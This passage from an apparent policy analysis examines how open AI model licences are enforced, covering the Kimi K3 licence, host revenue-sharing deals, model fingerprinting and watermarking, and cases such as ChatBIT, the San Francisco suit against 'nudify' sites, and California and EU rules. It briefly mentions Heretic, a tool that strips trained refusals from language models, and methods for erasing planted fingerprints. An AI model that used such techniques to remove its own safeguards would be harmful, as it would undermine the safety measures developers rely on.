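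The count shows that people shared the models despite the hubs' rules and the behavioural terms on base models such as Stable Diffusion. It doesn't measure how many people used them to make sexual images, although many of the models' descriptions indicated that purpose.

Gorwa and Veale had suggested that campaigners could pressure hubs through their payment processors. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing payment companies' demands as well as new laws. Its card processor dropped it that month anyway. Civitai had tolerated these models through years of criticism, so the threat to its income probably mattered more than any licence. The ban fails the test of conduct for the base models' developers, because their restrictions didn't cause it.

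Users then moved many of the banned models elsewhere. By July 2025 the news site 404 Media had found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

### A hub that rejected the licence

A hub can also refuse to carry a model because of the developer's terms. In June 2024 Stability AI released a version of Stable Diffusion 3 under a non-commercial licence, with a paid licence for commercial creators. Within days the hub Civitai suspended every model based on it, because it worried that the licence gave Stability too much control over later versions and over other models trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.

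Civitai worried that a user might spend weeks adapting Stability's new model, only for Stability or a future owner of the company to demand the adapted version's removal. Civitai lost little by refusing to host the model, because many users already disliked it for producing badly distorted human bodies.

In early July Stability admitted that its licence had caused confusion and replaced it with one that allowed free commercial use by people and companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Other critics also contributed to the change, but Civitai's refusal cut the model off from the community most likely to build on it, and a developer that needs a hub's audience has to write terms that the hub will accept.

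### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

Moonshot wrote a different kind of restriction for Kimi K3 in July 2026. The licence on the model's Hugging Face page begins like the MIT licence. It gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify and sell the weights and accompanying code, subject to five clauses.

Clause 1 requires people to include the copyright notice and licence in all copies, and to obey applicable laws. It sets the only limit on how people use the model. The licence doesn't list forbidden uses, so it doesn't ban lawful harassment or require anyone to filter requests.

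Clause 2 covers companies that sell access to the model. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving other people access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

The threshold counts all of the group's revenue. A cloud company with $500 million in sales needs an agreement even if K3 would bring in only $50,000. It also needs one before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", which would include a feature in its own shopping app. Fine-tuning K3 first doesn't remove the requirement, because the clause also covers derivative works.

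The definition excludes companies that build K3 into a specific feature of a product for end users and companies that only relay requests to a model that someone else hosts.

**Clause 3** keeps Kimi K2's requirement to display the model's name, with the same thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, but the name is now "Kimi K3". The revenue threshold applies to the product's revenue, not the whole group's.

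**Clause 4** exempts two kinds of use from clauses 2 and 3. The first is internal use, meaning neither the model nor its outputs reach anyone outside the company. The second is use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners", the hosting companies it has approved. The licence doesn't explain how a host becomes certified.

**Clause 5** disclaims all warranties and liability.

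These invented companies show how the clauses fit together:

| Company | Needs a separate agreement | Must display "Kimi K3" |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue that sells access to K3 | No | No |
| A cloud group with $500 million in annual revenue that earns $50,000 from K3 | Yes | Not while its K3 service is small |
| A software maker that runs K3 itself for one feature of an accounting product earning $30 million a month | No | Yes |
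| The same software maker, using a certified partner | No | No |
| A bank that uses K3 only for internal staff work | No | No |

The exemption for internal use doesn't cover a consultancy that drafts client reports with K3, because it gives the outputs to other people. The consultancy doesn't need a separate agreement, since it isn't selling access to the model. But if its advisory service earns more than $20 million a month, clause 3 seems to require the model's name on the service's user interface. A printed report has no user interface, and the licence has no rule for this case.

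The licence also doesn't provide for audits or name a court for disputes. Moonshot can include an audit clause and name a court in its agreements with the large hosts.

### Which hosts made a deal

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. A commenter on Hugging Face argued that no company could host K3 without permission, since the hardware would cost about $1 million. That doesn't follow, because a company with $10 million in revenue might well afford the hardware, though it would struggle to compete with Amazon.

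Two days after Moonshot published the weights, Together AI (2026) announced a partnership covering K3 and every later open model from Moonshot. It is one of several hosts that have confirmed a relationship with Moonshot. Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter citing Reuters, reports that DigitalOcean's chief executive confirmed a commercial agreement and that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. Neither company published a revenue-share percentage.

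The largest cloud companies took longer. In late August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Amazon began offering K3 through its Bedrock service on 21 September. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect and that Alibaba Cloud had made a similar deal (吕, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, 2026).

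Microsoft's customers already had access to K3 by then. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handled identity and billing while the hosting company Fireworks AI ran the model. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, lists Fireworks as the publisher and calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product". Microsoft could argue that it was only relaying requests, which clause 2 allows without a separate agreement.

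| Host | Public evidence of a deal over K3 |
|---|---|
| Together AI | Announced a partnership in July 2026 |
| DigitalOcean | Its chief executive confirmed an agreement |
| Chinasoft International | Disclosed that it shares revenue |
| Amazon | Yicai reported revenue sharing from September |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yicai reported a similar deal |
| Baseten | Thanked Moonshot for early access to the weights |
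| Fireworks AI | Runs K3 for Microsoft's customers and had an authorised partnership over Kimi K2.5 |
| Google | Was in talks in August |
| Nebius, Parasail, Databricks, Makora | Offer K3, but the basis is unclear |

The companies in the last row may still be complying with the licence, since a host may have a confidential agreement or earn less than $20 million. There seem to be no public accusations that a host has served K3 without a required agreement, but outsiders usually couldn't tell because the agreements are private. Researchers therefore can't measure compliance from the list of hosts.

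Prices are another clue. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found K3 on seven providers through OpenRouter, most charging the same as Moonshot. Little had changed by November, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), a comparison by DeepInfra, which also hosts the model. Seven of the eight outside hosts in its main table charged exactly what Moonshot did, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Makora charged $1 for input and the same $15 for output. DeepInfra's own prices were 5% below Moonshot's.

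If the hosts that signed pay Moonshot 30%, a host that avoided the fee and passed on the whole saving could charge $2.10 for input and $10.50 for output. No host in the comparison charged that little for output, so none was obviously using an unpaid royalty to undercut the others the way Blur did with NFTs. But a host that avoided the fee could also keep the money and charge normal prices.

Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* calls the hosts' similar prices surprising, because the hosts have different costs and could set their own prices. It gives no evidence that Moonshot fixed them. The revenue share may discourage discounts by raising every host's costs, or the hosts may be copying the developer's list price for a model that is expensive to run.

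### How Cursor complied without showing the name

Moonshot was making private deals over its models before it wrote the K3 licence. Users traced Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5 in March 2026 only because Cursor had left references to Kimi in place. If Cursor had removed them, users would have needed a technique such as fingerprinting, which checks a derivative's behaviour or weights for signs of its base model.

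In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its use of K2.5 through Fireworks as authorised, although Cursor appeared to have broken the licence's requirement to name the model.

That effectively settled the question of compliance, because Moonshot was the party entitled to the credit and it had no complaint. Moonshot didn't say in its statement whether the partnership waived the naming duty, whether Cursor's product was large enough to trigger that duty, or what Fireworks paid.

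Four months later Moonshot put a similar arrangement into the K3 licence. Under clause 4, a company that uses K3 through a certified partner doesn't have to display the name. A host that signs with Moonshot can therefore use this exemption to attract customers. Together AI already advertises it to customers who fine-tune Kimi models, offering them "the flexibility to remove the attribution".

This makes the naming duty less useful for tracing models, because the companies most likely to exceed the threshold are also the most likely to use a large host, which lets them leave the name out. Moonshot seems willing to give up some publicity in return for revenue.

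### Why the fee may hold when a harassment ban does not

The difference must come from the chance of a penalty and the value of good relations with the developer, rather than the cost to the host. In the earlier example of ten hosts, each earned $1 million a year and would lose $50,000 by refusing a forbidden use. A 30% revenue share would cost each host $300,000, yet hosts have agreed to share revenue with Moonshot.

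A host can't easily hide a breach of clause 2. It has to advertise K3 to attract customers, and Moonshot can read the advertisements and check its own records to see whether the host has signed. K3 is also too large for a host to mistake it for an unrestricted model, even if an uploader mislabels it. To find out whether somebody used K3 for harassment, by contrast, Moonshot would need the messages, which are on the host's machines.

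Moonshot can also offer hosting companies early access to its models and an endorsement of their service. It launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Baseten says in *How to build a day zero API for Kimi K3* that early access to the weights helped it offer the model from the first day. Under its agreement with Moonshot, Together AI is promised each new open model at launch and can advertise that Moonshot has validated the quality of its service.

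Early access is valuable because models go out of date quickly. By November the testing company Artificial Analysis had marked K3 as deprecated and was recommending Kimi K3.1 Pro. A host that refused to deal with Moonshot could have saved a few months of fees on K3 and then been late to host its replacement. Early access gives hosts a much stronger reason to deal with Moonshot than the small chance of a lawsuit over weights that copyright may not protect.

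The K3 terms do seem to have changed how hosting companies behave. Interconnected explains that a host could download the weights of earlier Kimi models and start selling access without contacting Moonshot. At least some companies now share revenue with Moonshot. They may also want technical help, and Fireworks had a partnership before the new licence existed, so the K3 terms don't explain every agreement.

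Moonshot can check whether a host has signed the agreement much more easily than whether it pays the full amount. A host could sign and then under-report its sales. When Wallstreetcn described the negotiations in August, Moonshot and the large cloud companies had not settled which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot would receive or how to audit the number of tokens sold.

Hosting companies have little incentive to enforce a behavioural restriction on their customers, because the developer probably wouldn't notice if they did nothing. Some, including Together AI and DeepInfra, also advertise zero data retention, which appeals to customers with confidential information. A host with such a policy can still filter requests as they arrive, but it can't review past conversations to investigate a complaint.

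K3's licence has no detailed list of forbidden uses, so it doesn't show whether hosts would enforce one. Klyman saw little evidence in 2024 that hosts enforced each developer's policy separately, and no clear example has emerged since. Hosts may well ban harassment under their own policies, but those rules would be the same whichever model a customer used.

The closest examples come from hubs. Hugging Face enforced another developer's ban on political use when it removed the Xi model. In November 2023, Civitai extended its content rules to all images generated on its site, including those that users don't post. Civitai could do this because it received the generation requests, as a hosting company does, but it was enforcing its own rules rather than a model developer's.

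Moonshot used its bargaining power to ask for a fee. A developer with the same power could also put a behavioural restriction in the contract. It could require the host to run a particular filter, for example, and check by sending test requests. But the developer would have to care enough about the restriction to risk losing a paying partner.

Other developers may adopt similar terms. According to Exploring ChatGPT, Alibaba was preparing to ask major commercial users of its Qwen3.8 Max model for a share of their revenue. As more developers adopt such terms, hosts have fewer free models to switch to, which makes the terms easier to sustain.

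### What a contract gives a government to regulate

A required agreement also creates a business relationship that a government can forbid. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks US courts might not let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, according to Interconnected. A download could count as a transfer of information, which some trade restrictions exempt. A host that downloads K2.5 and runs it on its own machines may never deal with Moonshot.

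Under the K3 licence, a large US host has to sign a contract and probably send money to China. Interconnected argues that this would make two existing US government powers easier to use. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies linked to foreign adversaries, and the government can put a company on a sanctions list that bars Americans from doing business with it.

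The risk to Moonshot is real. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly raised the possibility of sanctions, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denied that this explained K3's performance. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports these accusations alongside the negotiations with the cloud companies and says the negotiations raise new national security concerns. Amazon nevertheless began offering K3 two months later.

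If the United States did impose sanctions, the licence could make them more effective. A large US host would need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3 but could not lawfully make one. It would have to either withdraw the model, or ignore the licence and hope that Moonshot couldn't enforce it in an American court. K2.5's licence requires no such agreement, so the host could argue that it was using information it already had.

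Sanctions would have less effect on a company that had already downloaded K3 for internal use, because clause 4 lets it keep using the model without a separate agreement. The government might find another way to restrict that company, but there would be no contract or payments to block.

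## Detecting a forbidden use and acting on it

Larch's developer needs to know that a person is running Larch and is using it to harass someone before it can act against them. Researchers can now identify many models even after further training, but no identification technique shows what someone does with a model on a private machine. Developers that learned of breaches have responded with public statements, legal notices and takedown requests, but none appears to have sued anyone over the usage terms of an open model.

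### Identifying the model

A fingerprint is a feature that lets a developer recognise its model after somebody has renamed or altered it. Some fingerprints arise from ordinary training, and the developer checks for them by comparing the suspect model's weights, or the numbers it computes while producing an answer, with those of the original. The developer can also add a fingerprint before release by training the model to give particular answers to secret questions. It then asks a suspect service those questions and checks whether the answers match.

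Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can make either type less distinct. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two methods that compare parameters gave clearly lower similarity scores for some fine-tuned models. A newer method that compares how the models carry out their computations gave scores close to 1 for all of them.

Results for secret questions are also encouraging. Most models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after further training on general instructions and medical conversations. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, does more damage. In tests in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), it erased several existing fingerprints, but those made with the paper's own method, SIMPRINT, remained readable.

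SIMPRINT treats a model's choices between answers as a code that the developer can still read after some of them change. Suppose Larch's developer picked 40 secret questions with two possible answers each. An unrelated model that answered at random would match all 40 of Larch's answers about once in a trillion tries. If fine-tuning changed six of Larch's answers, the developer could accept any model that matched at least 34 as derived from Larch, and a model answering at random would still pass only about once in 240,000 tries.

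That would be strong evidence against one suspect service. It would be weaker if the developer searched a whole hub, because the chance that at least one of 100,000 unrelated models would pass by luck is about one in three. Real models also don't answer at random, so the developer would first have to test the questions on models it knows are unrelated.

Most of these papers test their authors' own methods on training data the authors chose. *CTCC* (2025), for example, used three datasets with between 6,000 and 52,000 examples, and a company that retrained a model much more heavily might get a different result. The paper also found that an older method, ProFlingo, worked better after fine-tuning than after pruning, which removes some of the weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a technique designed to erase planted fingerprints while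 keeping the model useful. A developer is therefore more likely to catch someone who carelessly relabels a model than someone who tries to hide its origin.

Fingerprints also have to resist false claims, because a rival that worked out the secret questions could claim the model as its own. *iSeal* (2025) proposes a fingerprint that only the holder of a secret key can trigger.

An output watermark is a detectable pattern in what a model produces. With text, the software that runs the model can use a secret key to favour some words slightly, so that the developer can measure the pattern in a long enough passage. This works best for a company that runs its own model, because users of open weights can switch to software that doesn't add the pattern. A developer can instead train the pattern into the weights, but later training may weaken it. Henderson and Lemley note that many people doubt whether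 anyone can reliably identify AI-generated content at all.

### Why the purpose stays hidden

Each kind of evidence could tell Larch's developer something different:

| Evidence | What the developer needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | The suspect model's files | The model is Larch or comes from it |
| Secret questions | A way to send requests to the model | A service runs Larch or a derivative |
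| Output watermark | Enough of the output | Larch probably produced it |
| Request logs | The hosting company's cooperation | What a customer asked for and received |

Only request logs record what people ask a model to do, and no hosting company keeps those logs when the model runs on a private machine. The developer can't send secret questions to that machine either. Even on a public service, the developer couldn't tell from the replies to those questions whether other customers were using the model to summarise invoices or write threats.

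A watermark helps only after somebody has shown the output to the developer. If a victim hands over a threatening message that contains Larch's pattern, the developer learns that Larch probably generated it but not who ran the model. Other forbidden uses may never produce anything public. For example, a lender that breaks a ban on automated credit decisions might send each rejected applicant only a standard letter.

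Reading a model's output may not show whether the use is forbidden. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email, which can look identical to a harmless message. Likewise, a threat could be dialogue for a novel. It becomes harassment when somebody sends it to a real person, and that step doesn't involve the model.

McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence to licences "severely lacking", partly because code scanners are poor at showing how a project uses a model. They suggest public channels where people could report violations, like the forums that open-source programmers use. For detecting breaches of behavioural restrictions, such reports seem more promising than fingerprinting, because a victim, customer or employee may know what the model is being used for. They would also help small teams that can't afford to monitor how their models are used.

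### What developers have done about breaches

Some of the best-known uses of open models were discovered because the people responsible left evidence in public. An outsider spotted Cursor's references to Kimi within hours of Composer 2's launch, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*.

Researchers who adapted Llama for China's military described their work in a paper. Reuters reported in November 2024 that some of them were from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers built ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The paper didn't make clear whether the military had put ChatBIT into service.

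Meta's usage policy banned military applications, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke the policy. It also argued that one outdated version of Llama mattered little given how much China was investing in AI. Meta announced no legal action and had no technical way to take the model back. Days later, it allowed US government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security to use Llama. Meta had written the ban and could make exceptions to it, but this one weakened any claim that the ban expressed a general objection to military AI.

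Meta had more success in May 2026 with Heretic, a free software project whose tool removes the refusals that developers train into language models. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a company representing Meta sent the project a legal notice, and the project removed all its Llama derivatives from its model repositories. AI Productivity takes the notice as a sign that Meta is willing to enforce its licence restrictions. Meta may have relied on a rule like the one in its Llama 3.2 policy against deliberately removing safety measures, but it could have objected to something else, such as the derivatives' names.

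The notice got Meta what it apparently wanted without a judge having to decide whether the licence was enforceable. However, anyone who had already downloaded the altered models could keep them, and anyone with the tool and a copy of Llama could make new ones.

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms, but they expected some to try. They said they had seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. No developer lawsuit over an open model's terms seems to have become public by early December 2026, although developers may have settled disputes privately.

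Cost is only part of the explanation. Henderson and Lemley point out that some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, and that lawyers might take a case about serious harm for free. They think the bigger problem is that the developers' legal claims are uncertain. They also expect companies to enforce terms that restrict competitors well before they enforce terms that protect the public.

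### San Francisco's case against "nudify" websites

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 websites that turned photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nudes, a use that image-model licences commonly forbid. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). SFist's *SF city attorney sues the websites that are cranking out AI deepfake* (2024) reports that a deputy city attorney linked several of the sites to Stable Diffusion.

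In the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), the city sues the websites' operators under California's Unfair Competition Law, accusing them of breaking state and federal laws on non-consensual intimate images. The case doesn't rely on Stable Diffusion's licence, so the city has to prove what the websites do, but not which model they run or whether the operators accepted a licence. The websites' purpose was easy to discover because the operators advertised it to attract paying users.

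Finding the operators was harder. One of the city's lawyers told the Los Angeles Times that the images carried no marks linking them to a particular website. Investigators got help from companies whose search engines or payment services the operators had used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI*. Some organisations that register internet addresses also agreed to help take the sites down.

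Briver LLC, the first defendant to settle, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running nonconsensual deepfake pornography websites. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) adds that ten sites were by then offline or inaccessible in California.

The case had grown to cover 22 websites by February 2026, when Chiu gave an update in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Eleven had shut down, at least in California. A second defendant had settled, and the city expected to win by default against at least three companies. It was still trying to deliver legal papers to another defendant, who lives in China. That July, the city sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their app stores, according to *Apple and Google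 ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026).

These results are better than any a developer is known to have won in court with its licence, but they are limited. A site blocked in California may still operate elsewhere, and the city may struggle to collect money from companies in Estonia or Britain that ignore the case. The models also remain available, as the city acknowledges in its complaint: older releases, and versions trained to make pornography, keep circulating after a developer adds safeguards to newer ones.

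### What a developer can do after finding a breach

The easiest response is for the developer to complain publicly, which requires no court or contract. This can work against a company that depends on its reputation. Meta publicly objected to ChatBIT, but a military research institute had little reason to care. The developer also needs to be sure of its facts, because a false fingerprint match could lead it to accuse an innocent company.

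A developer that detects a forbidden use can also terminate the licence. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, notes that the Llama 3 licence lets Meta do this immediately after any breach, without allowing time to fix it. That is a serious threat to a hospital or bank with Llama in a working product. But the model keeps running after the licence ends, and a person who ignored the terms can ignore the termination notice too. For a cautious company that made a mistake, a deadline for fixing the breach would probably achieve more. Linux developers took this approach when they offered first-time offenders 30 days to fix a breach.

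A hub or hosting company can remove a public copy or close a customer's account on request. Such requests work best before many people have downloaded the files, or when the model is too large for most people to run themselves. Meta failed to remove the first Llama because copies kept appearing. Heretic's altered models were easier to remove from public view because one project had published them and chose to cooperate.

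Unlike the other responses, a lawsuit could force people to hand over evidence. A US court could order a hosting company to disclose records that might reveal the user's name and purpose. However, the developer would need enough evidence to start the case and a legal right to enforce. If it won, an injunction would normally bind only the people in the case and those working with them, so a stranger with another copy of the model could keep using it. Damages are also hard to calculate for a model that the developer gave away.

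Larch's developer should therefore match the response to the offender. It could ask a hosting company that has mistakenly dropped the harassment ban to restore it by a fixed date. If somebody uploads a version of Larch made for harassment, the developer should go straight to the hub, because speed matters more. It may not be able to do anything useful about an anonymous user at home except help the victim or the police with technical evidence.

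### Whether unenforced terms still help

Defenders of usage restrictions can reply that a term may be useful even if nobody ever sues over it. Henderson and Lemley, like Klyman, think companies may comply to avoid a lawsuit, even one they would probably win. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts that the law wouldn't enforce.

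Some companies handle model licences carefully. The security company CrowdStrike, for example, reproduces the Llama 3.1 licence in its product documentation. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for people who aren't sure whether the Llama terms permit their use, which suggests that some ask before they act. Neither example shows that anyone gave up a forbidden use.

Terms may also establish a norm among AI researchers. Henderson and Lemley mention a report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on output from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied training its chatbot on ChatGPT data, and the researcher soon returned. The story concerns a closed model and a commercial restriction, so it is weak evidence of whether people would respect a harassment ban on an open one.

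The websites in the San Francisco case show the risk of relying on rules that nobody enforces. According to the city's complaint, one of them told users to get consent from the people in their photographs but accepted any picture without checking. Its operators had no reason to turn away paying customers.

Unenforced terms can also deter good-faith researchers without stopping people who want to misuse the model. Meta's ban on removing Llama 3.2's safety measures, for example, has no exception for good-faith research, so a careful researcher might cancel a test that would have exposed a weakness. Developers can reduce this harm by writing a research exception into the licence.

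Policymakers may also assume that banning a use prevents it. When the US government asked in 2024 how open models might affect areas such as healthcare and policing, Meta pointed to its responsible-use guides and to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. Those prohibitions were not evidence that users complied.

The best-supported claim is that licence terms help get models taken down. Hugging Face cited a licence when it removed the model of Xi Jinping's voice, and Heretic's makers removed their Llama derivatives after a legal notice, both without a lawsuit. The terms plausibly affect cautious companies too, and that effect may be larger, but nobody has measured it.

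Meta has since given up this advantage for its newest open model. Willison (2026) reports that the company released Muse Glimmer in September under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not ban military use or the removal of safeguards. If Heretic's makers publish an altered version of Muse Glimmer and keep the notices that Apache requires, Meta will have no licence term to cite against them.

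## Backing the restriction with statute, technical limits or controlled access

Laws against harmful acts apply to a model's users even if its licence forbids nothing, as with Muse Glimmer. Lawmakers can bind people who never accepted a licence, and developers can change what the weights contain or who receives them. California briefly required developers to revoke offenders' licences, then in September 2026 allowed them to warn offenders instead. European guidelines leave room for narrow safety restrictions in an open-source licence, but not for most commercial restrictions. Models trained without dangerous material have resisted tampering better than models given safeguards afterwards, but leaving out that material can't prevent harassment, which takes no special knowledge. Keeping the weights private gives a developer the most control, but prevents others from studying, modifying or running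 them.

### Laws against the act itself

A law against harassment applies to C, who used a relabelled copy of Larch to abuse a former colleague, just as it applies to someone who writes the messages by hand. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures deal with serious misuse than leave it to private terms.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

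These laws cost developers almost nothing, because the public pays for the investigators and courts. They fail when nobody can find the offender, or when the offender lives abroad and ignores the case, as some of San Francisco's defendants have. They usually apply only after somebody has been hurt. They also don't cover lawful conduct that the developer objects to, such as leaving "Built with Larch" off a product.

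### California's duties on developers and hubs

California's AI Transparency Act protects a feature of the model and doesn't ban any use. Companies that make image, video or audio generators must, where technically feasible, put a hidden label in the output. The label gives the company's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also provide a free tool that reads the label. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the Act, lists deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation among the harms that prompted it.

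The original 2024 Act required developers to bind licensees by contract to keep the labelling feature, according to the text in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). If a developer learned that a licensee had disabled the feature, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The revocation rule lasted only 59 days. On 30 September, SB 1000 took effect immediately and replaced the rule with what Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) calls a process of notice, remediation and reporting. CalMatters (2026) publishes the full text.

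| | From 2 August 2026 | From 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose system has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Anyone who produces a system that is publicly accessible in California |
| When licensing the system | Require by contract that the licensee keep the labelling feature | Tell the licensee about its duties under the Act |
| On learning of a breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licensee's authorisation or send a notice within 72 hours |
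| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and offering it, and report back |
| If the licensee doesn't comply | Government lawyers may seek an injunction | The developer reports it to the state Attorney General |

Larch produces text, which the Act doesn't cover, so suppose its developer also publishes an image generator called Larch-Image. A programmer disables the label and uploads the modified model. The developer finds out at noon on 1 March and has until noon on 4 March to act. If it waits until that deadline to send a notice, the programmer has until noon on 8 March to restore the label or withdraw the model. The Act sets no deadline for the developer's report to the Attorney General.

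The developer must act only if it knows that an "identifiable" licensee broke the rule, and it has no duty to investigate. This spares small developers from having to monitor strangers, but it also gives them a reason to avoid learning about violations.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For a developer, each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of non-compliance could cost $150,000. The daily counting rule does not list licensees, and SB 1000 removed the clause that let government lawyers seek an injunction against them. A licensee might therefore risk only $5,000, while in the earlier example the forbidden use was worth ten times that to each host every year. The authorities could perhaps use another law, as San Francisco did with the Unfair Competition Law.

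From 1 January 2027, a model hub (a website that offers weights for download) may not "knowingly" make available a system that doesn't add the required labels. The duty applies to hubs of any size, and SB 1000 widened it by extending the labelling rule to small developers. *AB 2713* (GovBuddy, 2026), signed on the same day as SB 1000, changes the rules for large online platforms but not the hub duty.

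A hub can remove a public copy whatever the licence allows, so it makes sense to place a duty on hubs. But the hub would have to find out whether each model adds labels, either by testing uploads, which costs money, or by trusting the uploaders. A cautious hub might block models from small developers, and a careless one could claim it didn't know that a model lacked labels. The rule doesn't cover a company that runs a model and sells access without offering the weights for download, though that company may have duties as a developer or licensee.

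The requirement that the label be "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" is also hard to meet with open weights, because users control the software as well as the weights. The developer can argue that nothing stronger is technically feasible, but it is unclear from the text whether that excuses a weak label, and a hub's lawyers will need to know by January.

### What revocation does to a copied file

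Revoking the programmer's licence would leave every copy of Larch-Image working, and the developer would still need copyright or a contract to enforce the revocation.

Sending a licensee a notice under the current Act is more useful to an open developer than terminating the licensee's authorisation. A licensee who receives a notice must repair the model or stop using it, "including a copy or modified version". The Act itself imposes this duty, so it doesn't depend on who owns the weights. But the Act doesn't mention a licensee whose authorisation the developer has terminated without sending a notice.

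Even then, the notice binds only the programmer. C, who found a relabelled copy and never took a licence from the developer, may not be a licensee. If C altered the model and offered it to the public, C might have duties as a developer. Running it privately would probably not trigger them.

In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in objecting to an earlier draft of SB 1000, which still made licence termination compulsory. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can safely build on each other's work. They also pointed out that the law already applied directly to people who modify and deploy a system, and they wanted a notice in the documentation to be enough.

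In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) replied that the coalition had not named any model that the law would keep off the market. Permissive licences let a redistributor add terms, and the GPL already ends when somebody breaches it. If another legal duty conflicts with the GPL, the GPL requires the distributor to stop distributing.

This is a good answer to the claim that such licences can never end, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. An MIT licence with an added revocation clause is no longer the licence that recipients' lawyers know. Disabling a label doesn't in itself breach the GPL, and stopping distribution would punish people who had kept the label. The enacted version avoids most of these problems by allowing a notice that leaves the licence in place.

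### What the European guidelines allow

The EU AI Act exempts developers of smaller open-source models from providing documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the models. It also exempts such developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licences qualify. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

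| Licence term or release condition | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Research or non-commercial use only | Disqualifies the licence |
| No redistribution | Disqualifies the licence |
| Extra permission above a number of users | Disqualifies the licence |
| A separate commercial licence for specific uses | Disqualifies the licence |
| Credit to the developer | Allowed |
| The same or comparable terms on derivatives | Allowed |
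| A specific safety restriction | Allowed if proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
| Checks on who downloads the model | Allowed for safety or security, if they don't discriminate unfairly |

The European Commission says a licence "must generally permit use for any purpose" but may reasonably restrict uses that pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". A licence with such a restriction can therefore still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, even though the Open Source Initiative would reject it.

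Larch would lose the exemption because large companies must buy a separate licence. The Commission also treats combining free academic use with paid commercial use as charging for the model, which is another ground for refusing the exemption. The duty to show Larch's name looks like permitted attribution. The harassment ban might also be permitted, and the narrow version covering threats and repeated unwanted messages would be easier to defend as proportionate than a ban on insults.

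The guidelines are less clear about whether a license can require derivatives to keep a safety restriction. The Commission expects recipients to be free to publish derivatives under different terms, including proprietary ones, but the license may require attribution and the same or comparable terms. A clause requiring derivatives to keep a harassment ban could count as a comparable-terms condition, but the Commission doesn't discuss that case, and its guidelines don't bind the courts.

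Most modifiers take on no duties of their own. Under the Commission's rough test, a modifier takes on duties if it used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model, and the Commission acknowledges that few currently do. The programmer who fine-tuned Larch on support transcripts would fall far below that threshold.

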